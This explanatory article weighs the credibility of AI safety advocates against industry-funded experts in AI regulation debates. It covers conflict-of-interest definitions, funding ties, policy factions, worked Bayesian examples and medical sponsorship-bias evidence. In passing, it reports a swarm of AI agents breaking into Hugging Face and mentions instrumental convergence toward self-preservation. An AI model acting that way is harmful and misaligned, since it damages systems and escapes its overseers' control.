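# Credibility of AI safety researchers' policy advocacy compared with industry-funded research on AI regulation

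## Who speaks on AI regulation, and what a conflict of interest is

Governments that want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) take advice from outsiders, many of whom have a stake in the outcome. Safety researchers, who work on preventing serious harm from AI and openly state that aim, help write bills and campaign for them. Companies that the bills would regulate also pay for studies, expert opinion and campaigns. Industry-funded research is research that companies with a stake in the result pay for, staff, or supply with data or computing power.

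Suppose a state legislator hears two witnesses on a bill that would make AI companies test their most powerful models before release. A safety researcher testifies that the state needs the bill because such models could help someone make a biological weapon. An economist whose institute takes money from AI companies testifies that the bill would drive developers away and prevent very little harm. The legislator cannot check either prediction before the vote. She can much more easily find out who pays each witness, where they used to work and what they have said before, so she may rely on that instead.

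Both sides encourage this, at least when the other side is under scrutiny. In late 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, claimed that a safety donor's "propaganda money" had bought a worldwide campaign of alarm (Fortune, 2025). Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, traced many such attacks to people linked to the AI industry and concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets", but also accepted that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism.

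### A risk of bias, not proof of it

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies pay for much of the research on their own products. The Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, published an influential report on the subject in 2009. The report starts from a profession's primary goals, such as valid research and good patient care, which the pursuit of money "or other secondary interests" can put at risk. Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* page gives the definition as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional judgement about a primary one.

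According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest* entry, a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. The University of New Mexico likewise tells its staff that finding a conflict does not imply that the person has behaved unethically. A computer scientist who owns shares in an AI company and testifies about AI law therefore has a conflict of interest even if the testimony is honest and correct. Pointing out the shares gives a reason to check the testimony but does not refute it. People disagree about how much such an interest should lower confidence in a claim.

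Financial interests are the easiest to see. *Understanding “interests”*, a 2025 paper on the history of the idea, lists payment for services, speakers' fees, paid board seats and company shares as financial interests. Non-financial interests include moral commitments, a career built on one view, and loyalty to a group. A professor who consults for an AI company has a financial interest in AI law. A researcher who has warned for fifteen years that AI could end human life has a non-financial interest, because they would lose standing, and perhaps friends, if good evidence emerged to the contrary.

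Scholars disagree about whether a non-financial interest can be a conflict of interest. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (2025) found the view that it can in 198 of 206 articles. The sources of conflict they listed included commitment to a school of thought, rivalry, political views and earlier public statements. That count measures opinion among people who chose to write about the subject, many of them presumably because it worried them. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, took the minority position. They pointed to substantial evidence that commercial sponsorship biases research at every stage, and argued that treating every interest as a conflict makes the real conflicts harder to manage. There is less research on the effects of non-financial interests, as *Understanding “interests”*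 acknowledges, though it describes the evidence of a problem as growing.

Who has a conflict of interest in the AI debate depends on the definition. If only money counts, a company economist has one and an unpaid campaigner for AI safety does not. Counting convictions too would give nearly everyone who testifies a conflict, and the label would no longer help a legislator tell witnesses apart. The simplest approach is to identify which kind of interest a speaker has, then ask what effect that kind of interest tends to have.

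### Disclosure, recusal and divestment

Institutions have three usual ways of dealing with a conflict of interest:

- **Disclosure** is a public statement of the interests an author or speaker has in the matter. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, begins by telling readers that Justen's employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, a funder that the guide goes on to describe.
- **Recusal** means stepping aside from a decision in which one has an interest. A scientist on a government panel who owns shares in an AI company would sit out the panel's vote on a rule for that company's models.
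- **Divestment** means giving up a financial stake in order to remove a conflict of interest. An AI policy adviser might sell all shares in AI companies before starting work on a bill.

Divestment can be partial. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who provide most of Coefficient Giving's funding, invested early in the AI company Anthropic. According to Justen, they reportedly moved that stake, worth more than $500 million, into a separate nonprofit in early 2025. Such a transfer means the couple no longer profit personally from the shares, but a nonprofit that keeps them will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

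Disclosure, divestment and recusal work better for financial interests than for strong beliefs. A researcher can disclose a belief but cannot give it up the way they could sell shares, and recusal would often mean no longer working on the subject.

### The speakers and who pays them

Universities pay academics' salaries, governments and foundations give them grants, and some academics take company money too. Even academics who take no company money work in a field that companies dominate. Only companies can afford the computing power that the most advanced models need, and Justen reports that 71% of new AI PhDs go into industry and 20% into academia, compared with a roughly equal split in 2011. An academic who testifies against a large AI company may be testifying against the likely employer of most of their students.

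Safety nonprofits get most of their funding from philanthropy. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Some safety nonprofits also act as third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test an AI company's models or check its safety practices. When a swarm of AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to analyse the breach.

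Researchers at AI companies receive salaries and often shares, so a law that lowers the company's value can cost them money. They also know things about unreleased models that outsiders cannot, which is why legislators want to hear from them.

Trade associations speak for the companies that fund them, while think tanks get their money from varying mixes of foundations, companies and individual donors. Work from both can look much like academic research. The Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology industry group, released a 65-page paper arguing that hostility to technology companies had driven voters away from the Democratic Party. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, called its argument "sharp". A reader can judge the polling in such a paper on its merits and still want to know that technology companies support the publisher.

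Investors have their own money at stake. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to the Leading the Future network of super PACs, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The AI company Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $40 million to a nonprofit whose network backs candidates who favour AI safety laws.

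### Effective altruism and Coefficient Giving

Much of the philanthropic money comes from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Its early followers focused on global poverty. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) gives mosquito nets and cheap eye surgery as typical causes. Over time, leading figures gave more weight to animals and to future generations, and so to dangers that could end human life. By 2019 they ranked AI that escapes human control as the most pressing of these dangers. The movement's reputation suffered badly in 2022 with the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a prominent donor.

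Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a major source of money for AI safety groups. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its work in that field to 2015, and Justen puts its spending on AI risk since 2016 at more than $530 million. That is a small part of the about $7 billion it had given away by September 2026, and it is also a major funder of global health and animal welfare. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that many staff come from outside effective altruism, but that the organisation pays for much of the movement's infrastructure.

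### Where safety and industry overlap

Anthropic is the main reason nobody can sort these speakers neatly into a safety side and an industry side. Former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI to take safety seriously enough. Its early investors included two of the safety movement's most influential donors, Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). FTX also invested $500 million, and Fortune (2025) reported that its stake later sold for $884 million to help repay the exchange's customers.

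People have also moved between the funder and the companies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, was on Anthropic's board until 2024. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic later in 2025. Carlsmith (2025) explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, and mentioned that the communications staff of both organisations had seen the post before it appeared.

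The financial link may grow. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders have promised 80% of their own, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. By one estimate, stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable wealth. If donors spent a tenth of it each year, Berger estimated, they would give roughly $40 billion annually across all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concluded that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Within the field, Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how exposed safety funding is to a crash in AI valuations, and suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily invested. Berger responded to the suspicion of partiality by saying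 that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

It is harder to tell whether this interest favors or opposes regulation. A strict safety law looks like a cost to every AI company, so a donor with AI shares who funds a campaign for one seems to be acting against their own financial interest. Critics reply that the rules would suit Anthropic and burden smaller rivals. They call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Anthropic has said that good governance requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself. If the rules would cost Anthropic more than they gained it, that is a statement against interest, a claim that hurts the speaker and so is less likely to be made if false. That would not apply if the rules kept competitors out. The answer depends on each bill, especially which companies it covers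 and how much compliance would cost them.

Not all safety groups defend Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a statement accusing the company of racing to build what it warns about.

### The camps in the debate

McQue (2026) told US public radio listeners in *The AI safety debate is confusing* that the debate has more than two sides. Gage counts six factions in American politics. One, the AI safety camp, wants binding rules for the most advanced developers because it thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic. The "Tech Right", which includes Sacks and Andreessen, wants faster development and says that regulation entrenches big companies and helps China. AI populists, whose funders include teachers' unions and technology workers, mainly object to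 who controls AI. Pro-Trump populists distrust the large technology companies and worry about jobs and children. Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

The sixth faction, AI ethics, criticises both companies and safety groups. It grew out of research on racial and other bias in AI systems, and Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, is among its best-known figures. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* makes a version of this criticism, arguing that talk of extinction encourages investment in AI, weakens the case for regulating the industry, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor belong to none of these factions. They regard AI as a transformative but "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, and reject both utopian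 and doomsday predictions.

So safety researchers face two seemingly conflicting charges. Sacks blames their warnings for turning the public against AI, while the ethics critics say the same warnings benefit the industry. Both could be partly right, since a warning that frightens voters might also convince investors that the technology is powerful. But a legislator who hears only that safety researchers "have an agenda" does not know whose agenda it is supposed to be. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Schneier recommends looking at the ideology behind every camp's claims, including those of the camp one agrees with.

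### Being trusted and deserving trust

People who argue about credibility often confuse perceived credibility with deserved credibility. Perceived credibility is whether an audience trusts a speaker, which surveys and experiments can measure. Deserved credibility is whether the audience should trust the speaker, which depends on the quality of the speaker's evidence, how the speaker's earlier claims have turned out, and whether people with the same kind of interest tend to be wrong.

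In his case against donors who fund AI safety work, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, saw more benefit than harm in AI. He took the gap as evidence of the effect of the donors' money. The two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of donations. Even if it could, it would show only that the warnings the donors funded had persuaded people, not that those warnings were false.

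The mistake is possible in the other direction too. Bero and Grundy open with a Scottish case from 2005, *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco*, which the tobacco company won. The judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, compared the company's well-paid expert witnesses with the unpaid experts on the smoker's side, and held that the paid ones were less biased. Whether he was right to trust them more depends on what each witness said about smoking and disease and how well the evidence supported it, not on whether the witness was paid.

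## Arguments for discounting or trusting a speaker with an interest

A listener who cannot check a claim can still ask whether the speaker would have made it even if it were false. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would make the claim if it were true divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. Hearing the speaker make the claim should raise the listener's confidence in it if the ratio is above 1, lower it if the ratio is below 1, and leave it unchanged if the ratio is exactly 1, because the speaker was then equally likely to make the claim either way. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used the ratio to study how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other.

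### A worked example

Suppose a legislator believes there is a 20% chance that some AI risk is serious. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Out of 100 such risks, she would expect 20 to be serious and 80 not to be. If a safety advocate warns about 95% of the serious risks and 80% of the others, that makes 19 justified warnings and 64 false alarms. Only 19 of the 83 warnings are justified, so hearing one should raise the legislator's belief from 20% to about 23%.

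Now suppose the warning comes from an employee of an AI company, who would lose a job or valuable shares by speaking out. Most people in that position would keep quiet even about a serious risk. If the employee would warn about 30% of serious risks and 5% of those that are not serious, six in ten warnings would be justified, and a listener who started with a 20% belief that the risk was serious should raise it to 60%. If a company spokesman would deny 70% of serious risks and 90% of those that are not, his denial should lower the listener's belief from 20% to about 16%.

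| What the legislator hears | Out of 20 serious risks | Out of 80 that are not | Likelihood ratio | Her belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate warns | 19 | 64 | 1.19 | 23% |
| The advocate does not warn | 1 | 16 | 0.25 | 6% |
| The employee warns at personal cost | 6 | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| The spokesman denies the risk | 14 | 72 | 0.78 | 16% |
| The spokesman does not deny it | 6 | 8 | 3 | 43% |

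The calculation also works with odds. A belief of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by the employee's ratio of 6 gives odds of 6 to 4, or 60%.

If the legislator decides that the advocate would have warned her whether or not the risk was serious, she should return to 20%, her estimate before he spoke, but she has no reason to go lower. People who say "of course he'd say that" often go from ignoring a statement to treating it as evidence for the opposite. That would make sense only if the advocate were more likely to warn about harmless risks than about serious ones.

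The result depends heavily on how often the listener thinks the speaker raises false alarms. If the advocate would warn about 20% of harmless risks instead of 80%, the same warning should leave the legislator 54% confident that the risk is real. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) describes a framework in which each decision maker sets their own likelihood ratio for whatever an expert reports. Two legislators can therefore hear the same testimony, reason correctly and still reach very different estimates because they disagree about how reliable the witness is.

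The employee's figures can also be disputed. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi criticises the common inference that a speaker deserves trust because they would not risk so much on a falsehood, and points out that its popularity does not make it sound. A personal sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Jacob Coxon forfeited equity when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. This made it harder to believe that he was after money, but could not show that he had judged the danger correctly. If employees who share a strong prior belief in AI danger would warn about 15% of harmless risks, the 60% in the example falls to 33%.

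### Who becomes a safety researcher

Critics of safety researchers in effect argue that the field has a high false-alarm rate. One reason they give is that few people choose a career in preventing AI catastrophes unless they already think one is fairly likely, so a poll showing that most safety researchers are worried gives little indication of whether the evidence would persuade anyone else.

*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, a post on an online forum, describes how informed opinion can come to favour a claim without any dishonesty, whether the claim is true or false. Suppose 1,000 people hear the first argument for an unusual claim, and half find it too weak to bother with the second. Half of the rest drop out at the second argument, and so on. After four rounds about 60 people remain, all persuaded, and they can truthfully say that nearly everyone who has studied the question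 in depth agrees with them. Each sceptic's reason for leaving will also look weak to most other people, because different sceptics left at different steps.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, fits this account but does not confirm it. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Perhaps learning the concepts makes people worry, or perhaps only worried people take the trouble to learn them, and a single survey cannot show which. But 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so some concern is common well beyond the people who know the safety literature.

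The usual reply is that every field selects for belief. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* gives the example of philosophy of religion, where most specialists are theists. Nobody supposes that this settles whether God exists, but few would refuse to read a philosopher of religion because of it. AI companies select too, since a person who thinks a product might kill people will often decline to help build it. (Anthropic, which attracted many of its staff by talking about the danger, is a partial exception.)

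This reply is correct, but if selection happens everywhere, then a count of opinions inside any field is weak evidence about the belief that led people to join it. Surveys of safety researchers or product engineers therefore cannot establish whether AI is dangerous. Selection has much less bearing on narrower findings. Someone who entered the field because they feared rogue AI can still report accurately that a particular model failed a particular test.

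Two readers of the forum post raised further objections. One had spent about four years reading critics of the case for AI risk and had come to trust them less, because many did not seem to understand the main points. The other noticed that if chance alone had filtered the believers, one more good counter-argument should change many of their minds. People with unusual convictions rarely behave like that. If the second reader is right, something stronger than chance keeps believers convinced, and their livelihoods and loyalties are two obvious candidates.

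### Salaries, grants and shared funders

In a 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen bluntly argued that professional AI safety experts have a financial interest in their warnings because they are "paid to be doomers". He borrowed economists' distinction between the "Baptists", who sincerely wanted the American ban on alcohol, and the "bootleggers", who profited from it, and he placed the safety experts with the bootleggers. Andreessen himself has a much larger financial stake than any researcher he was describing, because his firm invests in AI companies.

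Goldman's more careful argument applies to any profession. Lawyers who defend a certain kind of case will keep hiring an expert witness only if the witness testifies strongly for them, so each testimony affects the witness's future income. Whole research communities that compete for funding can have a similar problem. Their members may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, who will struggle to notice because the people best able to correct the exaggeration share the same interest. An AI safety nonprofit also has an interest in its conclusions, because finding that the danger was small would be a reason to close it.

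Safety researchers reply that many of them could earn more at an AI company, with shares on top of the salary, so greed is a poor explanation for why they work at a nonprofit. This answers the claim that they entered the field for money better than the claim that money affects them once they are there. A policy analyst who has spent ten years on AI risk may have no better-paid alternative, and would lose income, colleagues and standing by announcing that the work was a mistake. Moving to a company also does not always require giving up a belief in AI risk. Carlsmith went to Anthropic to work on the character of its models, a job for which years of writing about AI danger were presumably an advantage.

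If safety researchers can be accused of overstating the risk because their jobs depend on it, companies can equally be accused of understating it because their profits do. Pointing to self-interest therefore cannot settle which side is more credible, unless someone can show that one side's incentive is stronger or that one side acts on its incentive more often.

A legislator who hears ten safety organisations testify for a bill may also give their number too much weight if they are not independent of one another. In the worked example, ten fully independent advocates, each with a ratio of 1.19, would together move her from 20% to about 58%. If nine of them simply repeat the first, the ten together should move her only to 23%, the same as the first would alone.

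Goldman illustrates this with a guru and his followers. Let H be the claim, X the guru and Y a follower. The follower's agreement adds weight only if

If X believes H, Y is more likely to believe H when H is true than when H is false.

Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X if Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right. Y doesn't have to agree every time. A follower who agrees with a guru 80% of the time adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. But Y can learn about the claim from X and still add evidence if Y listens to X's reasons and looks for objections X missed before agreeing, because Y then has a real chance of catching a mistake.

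By this standard, a shared funder is a reason to suspect that groups are not independent, but not proof. If Coefficient Giving chooses grantees because they share its view of AI, their agreement adds little to the funder's own judgement. But two grantees that test different models with different methods could each find that the funder was wrong. Their independence depends on whether they would publish that result and whether they would still have a budget afterwards.

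Shared beliefs, like shared financial interests, can make agreement between two speakers weaker evidence. Matthew Petti argued in the libertarian magazine *Reason* (2026) that leaders of AI companies and the people warning about AI start from the same philosophical assumptions. He quoted the philosopher Émile Torres, who calls their quarrel a "narcissism of small differences". If he is right, an Anthropic executive's agreement with a safety nonprofit about superintelligence is weaker evidence than an outsider's agreement would be. Petti's observation does not show that the shared assumptions are wrong, because people who found the same argument convincing would also end up sharing assumptions.

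### The same questions for company-funded experts

Company-funded experts do badly on most of these tests. Their financial interest is usually larger and its direction is easier to predict. A company chooses whom to hire and which studies to release, and employees who object strongly tend to leave. This can affect what the public hears even if no one lies. For example, if legal review keeps delaying reports that suggest a need for costly rules, staff will soon learn to choose other topics.

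Companies' allies can also repeat one another. Five trade associations and think tanks with the same members and donors may file separate comments on a bill, and a legislator should be as wary of counting those as five independent opinions as she is of counting ten safety nonprofits as ten. There is also direct evidence from other industries that sponsorship matters. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with company sponsors.

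The best argument for listening to company experts is their inside knowledge. An engineer who has seen the safety tests of an unreleased model can say whether it gives useful help with a biological weapon, while an outside researcher has to guess from older models. But this knowledge makes a speaker's statements stronger evidence only if it affects what the speaker says. If a spokesman would deny the risk whatever the tests showed, having read the results doesn't make his denial more informative. A legislator should want someone who knows the facts and is free to report bad ones. She can make a company more likely to report them by asking for specific statements under oath, because a false answer about a named test could later harm the company far more than a vague reassurance would.

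Mela (2024), in *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition*, compares imaginary scientists who study the health effects of a food ingredient. An "advocate" has built a career on showing that the ingredient is harmful, takes no industry money and declares no conflict of interest. A "consultant" has sold expert advice to food companies without lobbying for them, and declares a conflict. Mela thinks the advocate has more to lose by being wrong. A company may also have hired the consultant for opinions the consultant already held, in which case the payment changed nothing.

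That defends the consultant's honesty but gives the listener little reassurance. If a company picks scientists who already agree with it and pays for them to travel, publish and testify, it can distort what legislators hear through selection alone, without changing any scientist's views. Philanthropists who fund people already worried about AI can produce the same effect.

Mela also discloses interests of his own. He worked for the food company Unilever until 2019, owns shares in it and has since consulted for several large food firms. Anyone can look up his most useful example, so his interests are not a reason to dismiss it. Researchers studying Nutri-Score, a food label used in Europe, found that unfavourable results were associated with industry interests and suspected a funding bias. A later analysis found that overwhelmingly positive results from the label's academic developers had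 heavily influenced the comparison. When funded and unfunded studies disagree, readers cannot tell from the gap alone which group is biased, or whether both are.

### Whether a conviction is a conflict of interest

People in medicine have argued for years about how to classify people like Mela's advocate. Bero and Grundy, who think that non-financial interests are generally not conflicts of interest, offer three rules of thumb. It must be possible in theory to eliminate a conflict, as a scientist can by selling shares. The bias must run in a consistent direction. A conflict's influence can also spread far beyond one person, because a sponsor can amplify the views it likes across a whole field. They argue that intellectual commitments fail these tests, because a scientist cannot get rid of disciplinary training and someone hungry for fame can find it on either side of a debate.

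They also fear that companies will benefit if institutions treat beliefs as conflicts of interest. They cite an analysis of experts whom the US Food and Drug Administration had kept off advisory panels for "intellectual conflicts of interest". In every case the resulting decision favoured industry, and the agency had never excluded anyone for supporting a drug. A legislature that barred witnesses with strong opinions about AI danger could make the same mistake, because people who have long warned about a product are easier to identify as opinionated than people who have quietly worked on it.

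Other institutions define the term more broadly. According to *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, the British body that writes national clinical guidelines requires members to declare a clear published opinion, or office in an advocacy group, as a personal interest. The World Association of Medical Editors includes "intellectual passion", which *Conflict of interest in peer-reviewed medical journals* explains as a tendency to favour positions that one has already taken. Long before these rules, the sociologist Max Weber held that religious and intellectual interests could sometimes drive people more strongly than economic ones, according to *Understanding “interests”*.

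In nutrition science, the dispute extended to researchers' own diets. Ioannidis and Trepanowski (2018), in *Disclosures in Nutrition Research*, proposed that authors should disclose strong beliefs about diet or diets they are highly committed to. A researcher who had been vegan for twenty years, for example, would say so in a paper about meat. They said this might "help everyone understand who is promoting what and why", and the obesity researcher Sharma (2018) quoted the passage with approval. DiChristina, a writer on bioethics, tried writing such a disclosure, which listed a diet of fish and vegetables, donations to animal sanctuaries and a liking for donuts.

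Jones and Carlberg (2018), in *Are disclosures in nutrition research really any different?*, replied that nobody suspects an exercise scientist of bias for cycling to work, and that a foundation linked to a maker of food supplements had helped endow Ioannidis's chair at Stanford. Their reply unintentionally supports the case for broader disclosure, because they declared no conflicts of interest even though six of the eleven works they cited had Jones or Carlberg as a co-author. These included studies of how much money healthier diets could save.

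*A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* covered 206 articles, only six of which discussed actual instances of such conflicts in research or publishing. The review describes one case in which a publisher retracted three papers on abortion, partly because authors had not declared ties to anti-abortion organisations. Reviewers who re-examined the papers also found faulty assumptions and errors in the data analysis.

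Bero and Grundy's tests for a conflict of interest draw a distinction among safety researchers that neither side of the AI debate usually makes. A paid job at an organisation that exists to promote the belief that AI may end human life arguably meets all the tests, because the researcher could resign, the pressure runs in one direction, and the funder can pay for many such jobs at once. Privately holding that belief does not clearly meet any of them. Bero and Grundy were mainly concerned with companies and did not consider this case, but their reasoning does not depend on the sponsor seeking a profit.

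Disclosure rules should probably still concentrate on money, because an open campaigner's beliefs are on the public record, while a consulting contract or shareholding may not be. Mela objects that readers see only industry ties declared, so they wrongly assume everyone else is neutral. Authors could easily answer that objection by adding a sentence that lists the bills they have campaigned for.

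### What role the speaker is playing

Knowing a speaker's interest is not enough to know what the speaker is trying to do. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for scientists in policy. A "pure scientist" publishes findings without regard to their use. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions that policymakers ask. An "issue advocate" uses evidence to argue for a particular policy, and an "honest broker of policy alternatives" sets out a range of options so that others can choose.

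Pielke accepted open advocacy but objected to what he called stealth issue advocacy, in which scientists claim to report only scientific findings while steering people towards a policy they favour. A safety researcher who helps write a bill and then testifies for it is an issue advocate, and a legislator can treat the testimony accordingly. The same researcher engages in stealth advocacy if she tells the legislator that the bill's threshold for regulating a model is a purely technical matter. A company-funded economist does the same if he chooses the assumptions that make a bill look worst and then presents the resulting estimate of its costs as neutral.

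The philosopher Heather Douglas showed in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that facts and policy are difficult to separate. Scientists have to decide how much evidence they need before accepting a claim, and Douglas argued that they should consider the harm that would follow if they were wrong. In earlier work she discussed an experiment on dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on several occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. Examining the slides cannot determine whether it is worse to risk excessive regulation by counting every doubtful case as a tumour or to risk public health by counting none.

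Douglas argued that values may legitimately help decide how strong the evidence must be, but may not replace evidence. Suppose a test suggests, with some uncertainty, that an AI model gives beginners useful help in making a pathogen. A safety researcher who mainly fears missing a danger might call for restrictions at once, while an economist who mainly fears losing new medicines might want a larger trial first. They can disagree in this way without either being corrupt. But concern for public safety or economic growth would not excuse either of them for omitting trials with unfavorable results.

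It is more useful for the legislator to ask each witness which mistake they are more anxious to avoid and what result would change their mind than to ask who pays them. If a witness cannot name any such result, their testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that it would have been the same whatever the evidence showed.

### Claims that anyone can check

The discussion so far has concerned testimony, where the listener relies on the speaker's word. When she can check an argument or a dataset for herself, its soundness does not depend on who produced it or why. Rejecting a claim merely because of its source is known as the genetic fallacy. If an AI company publishes the full records of a safety test and an independent laboratory reruns it and gets the same result, the company's funding is no longer a good reason to dismiss the finding.

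Andreessen accepts this principle in the same essay in which he accuses safety experts of being paid for their views. He writes that impugning people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve consideration on the merits. He also argues that predictions of human extinction offer no testable hypothesis. A safety researcher can answer that argument by describing a test or by explaining why a society should sometimes act on dangers it cannot safely test, but not by pointing to Andreessen's investments.

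Medical researchers have written a similar principle into their guidance. Under the Cochrane Handbook, a manual for reviewing medical studies, reviewers should not rate a well-designed trial as more biased just because its investigators have conflicts of interest, according to Mela. The GRADE group, which develops methods for rating medical evidence, likewise sees no need for a separate category of funding bias, because reviewers already check for problems such as selective reporting.

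Bero and Grundy are less confident that checking a study catches every problem. They point to a sponsorship bias that remains after researchers account for differences in method, and suggest that it enters through the choice of question, the conduct of the study and the decision about what to report. A reviewer can examine a published trial closely without learning about another that the sponsor cancelled. Safety funders could distort a field in the same way if they paid for many studies of how AI might cause disasters and none of what regulation would cost, even if each study were sound. Knowing who funded a study therefore helps a reader ask what research is missing, but it is a poor reason to reject the study's result.

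Some organisations try to make their work easier for distrustful readers to check. Carlsmith describes a research team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that investigated the beliefs about AI behind the organisation's grants. The team wanted a thoughtful reader who did not trust its staff to be able to follow the reasoning in its reports and then either accept it or say where it went wrong. It expected that most of its audience would never read the reports that closely, but hoped that some would check parts of them. This helps only if people with the necessary skill and no stake in the funder's approval do the checking.

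Most legislators cannot check a technical argument themselves. Goldman calls statements that only specialists can assess "esoteric", and notes that some later become easy for everyone to assess. Few people can calculate the date of a distant solar eclipse, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the astronomer was right. He therefore thinks a speaker's past record may be a layperson's best guide. Nobody can wait to see whether AI causes human extinction before deciding whom to believe, but both sides also make predictions that can be checked sooner. Safety researchers predict what the next models will be able to do, and opponents of regulation predict which companies will leave a state if a bill passes. A legislator can list these predictions and compare them with what happened, without guessing at anyone's motives.

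## Company funding of academic research and its effect on findings

Researchers have studied the effect of company money most thoroughly in medicine, where thousands of trials address similar questions and most reports name their funder. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and three colleagues, is a widely cited review from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. Bero also wrote the paper with Grundy on non-financial interests. The review drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funders. Together, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The five reviewers had written some of these papers themselves, so they had a non-financial interest in the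 answer.

### Drug and device trials

The Cochrane reviewers found that company-sponsored studies had favourable results on whether a product worked 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 studies without company money favoured a product, these ratios would imply about 64 favourable results and 67 favourable conclusions in every 100 company-sponsored studies. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers compared findings about harms, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

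The company-sponsored studies did at least as well as other studies on the usual checks of method. They were about as likely to assign patients to treatments properly, keep track of them and report the planned outcomes. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment.

A trial can pass all these checks and still favour its sponsor. If a company tests its new painkiller against a weak dose of a rival drug, the new drug will probably do better, even if the staff randomise and blind the patients perfectly. The sponsor can also influence how researchers analyse the data, as Medical Xpress (2017) explained in its account of the review. Authors can then describe a mediocre result as a strong one. In the six papers that compared conclusions with results, the two agreed less often in company-sponsored studies than in others (a ratio of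 0.83).

Readers cannot tell from these ratios how far to discount a particular company study. In an invented example, half of 100 new drugs work, and trials without company money give favourable results for 40 of the 50 that work and 10 of the 50 that do not. A drug with a favourable result then has an 80% chance of working. With a ratio of 1.27, company trials would give about 64 favourable results instead of 50. If the 14 extra results all came from drugs that do not work, the chance would fall to 63%. But if companies ran equally honest trials and were better at picking drugs to test, so that 73 in 100 worked, they would also get about 64 favourable results, and the chance would be above 90%.

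The Cochrane reviewers think their figures indicate bias. The mismatch between results and conclusions supports this view, because picking better drugs would not make authors overstate their results. More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of heavily cited trials funded only by companies favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those funded jointly by companies and others. Both figures are probably high partly because doctors cite successful treatments more often than failures.

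### Drinks and infant formula

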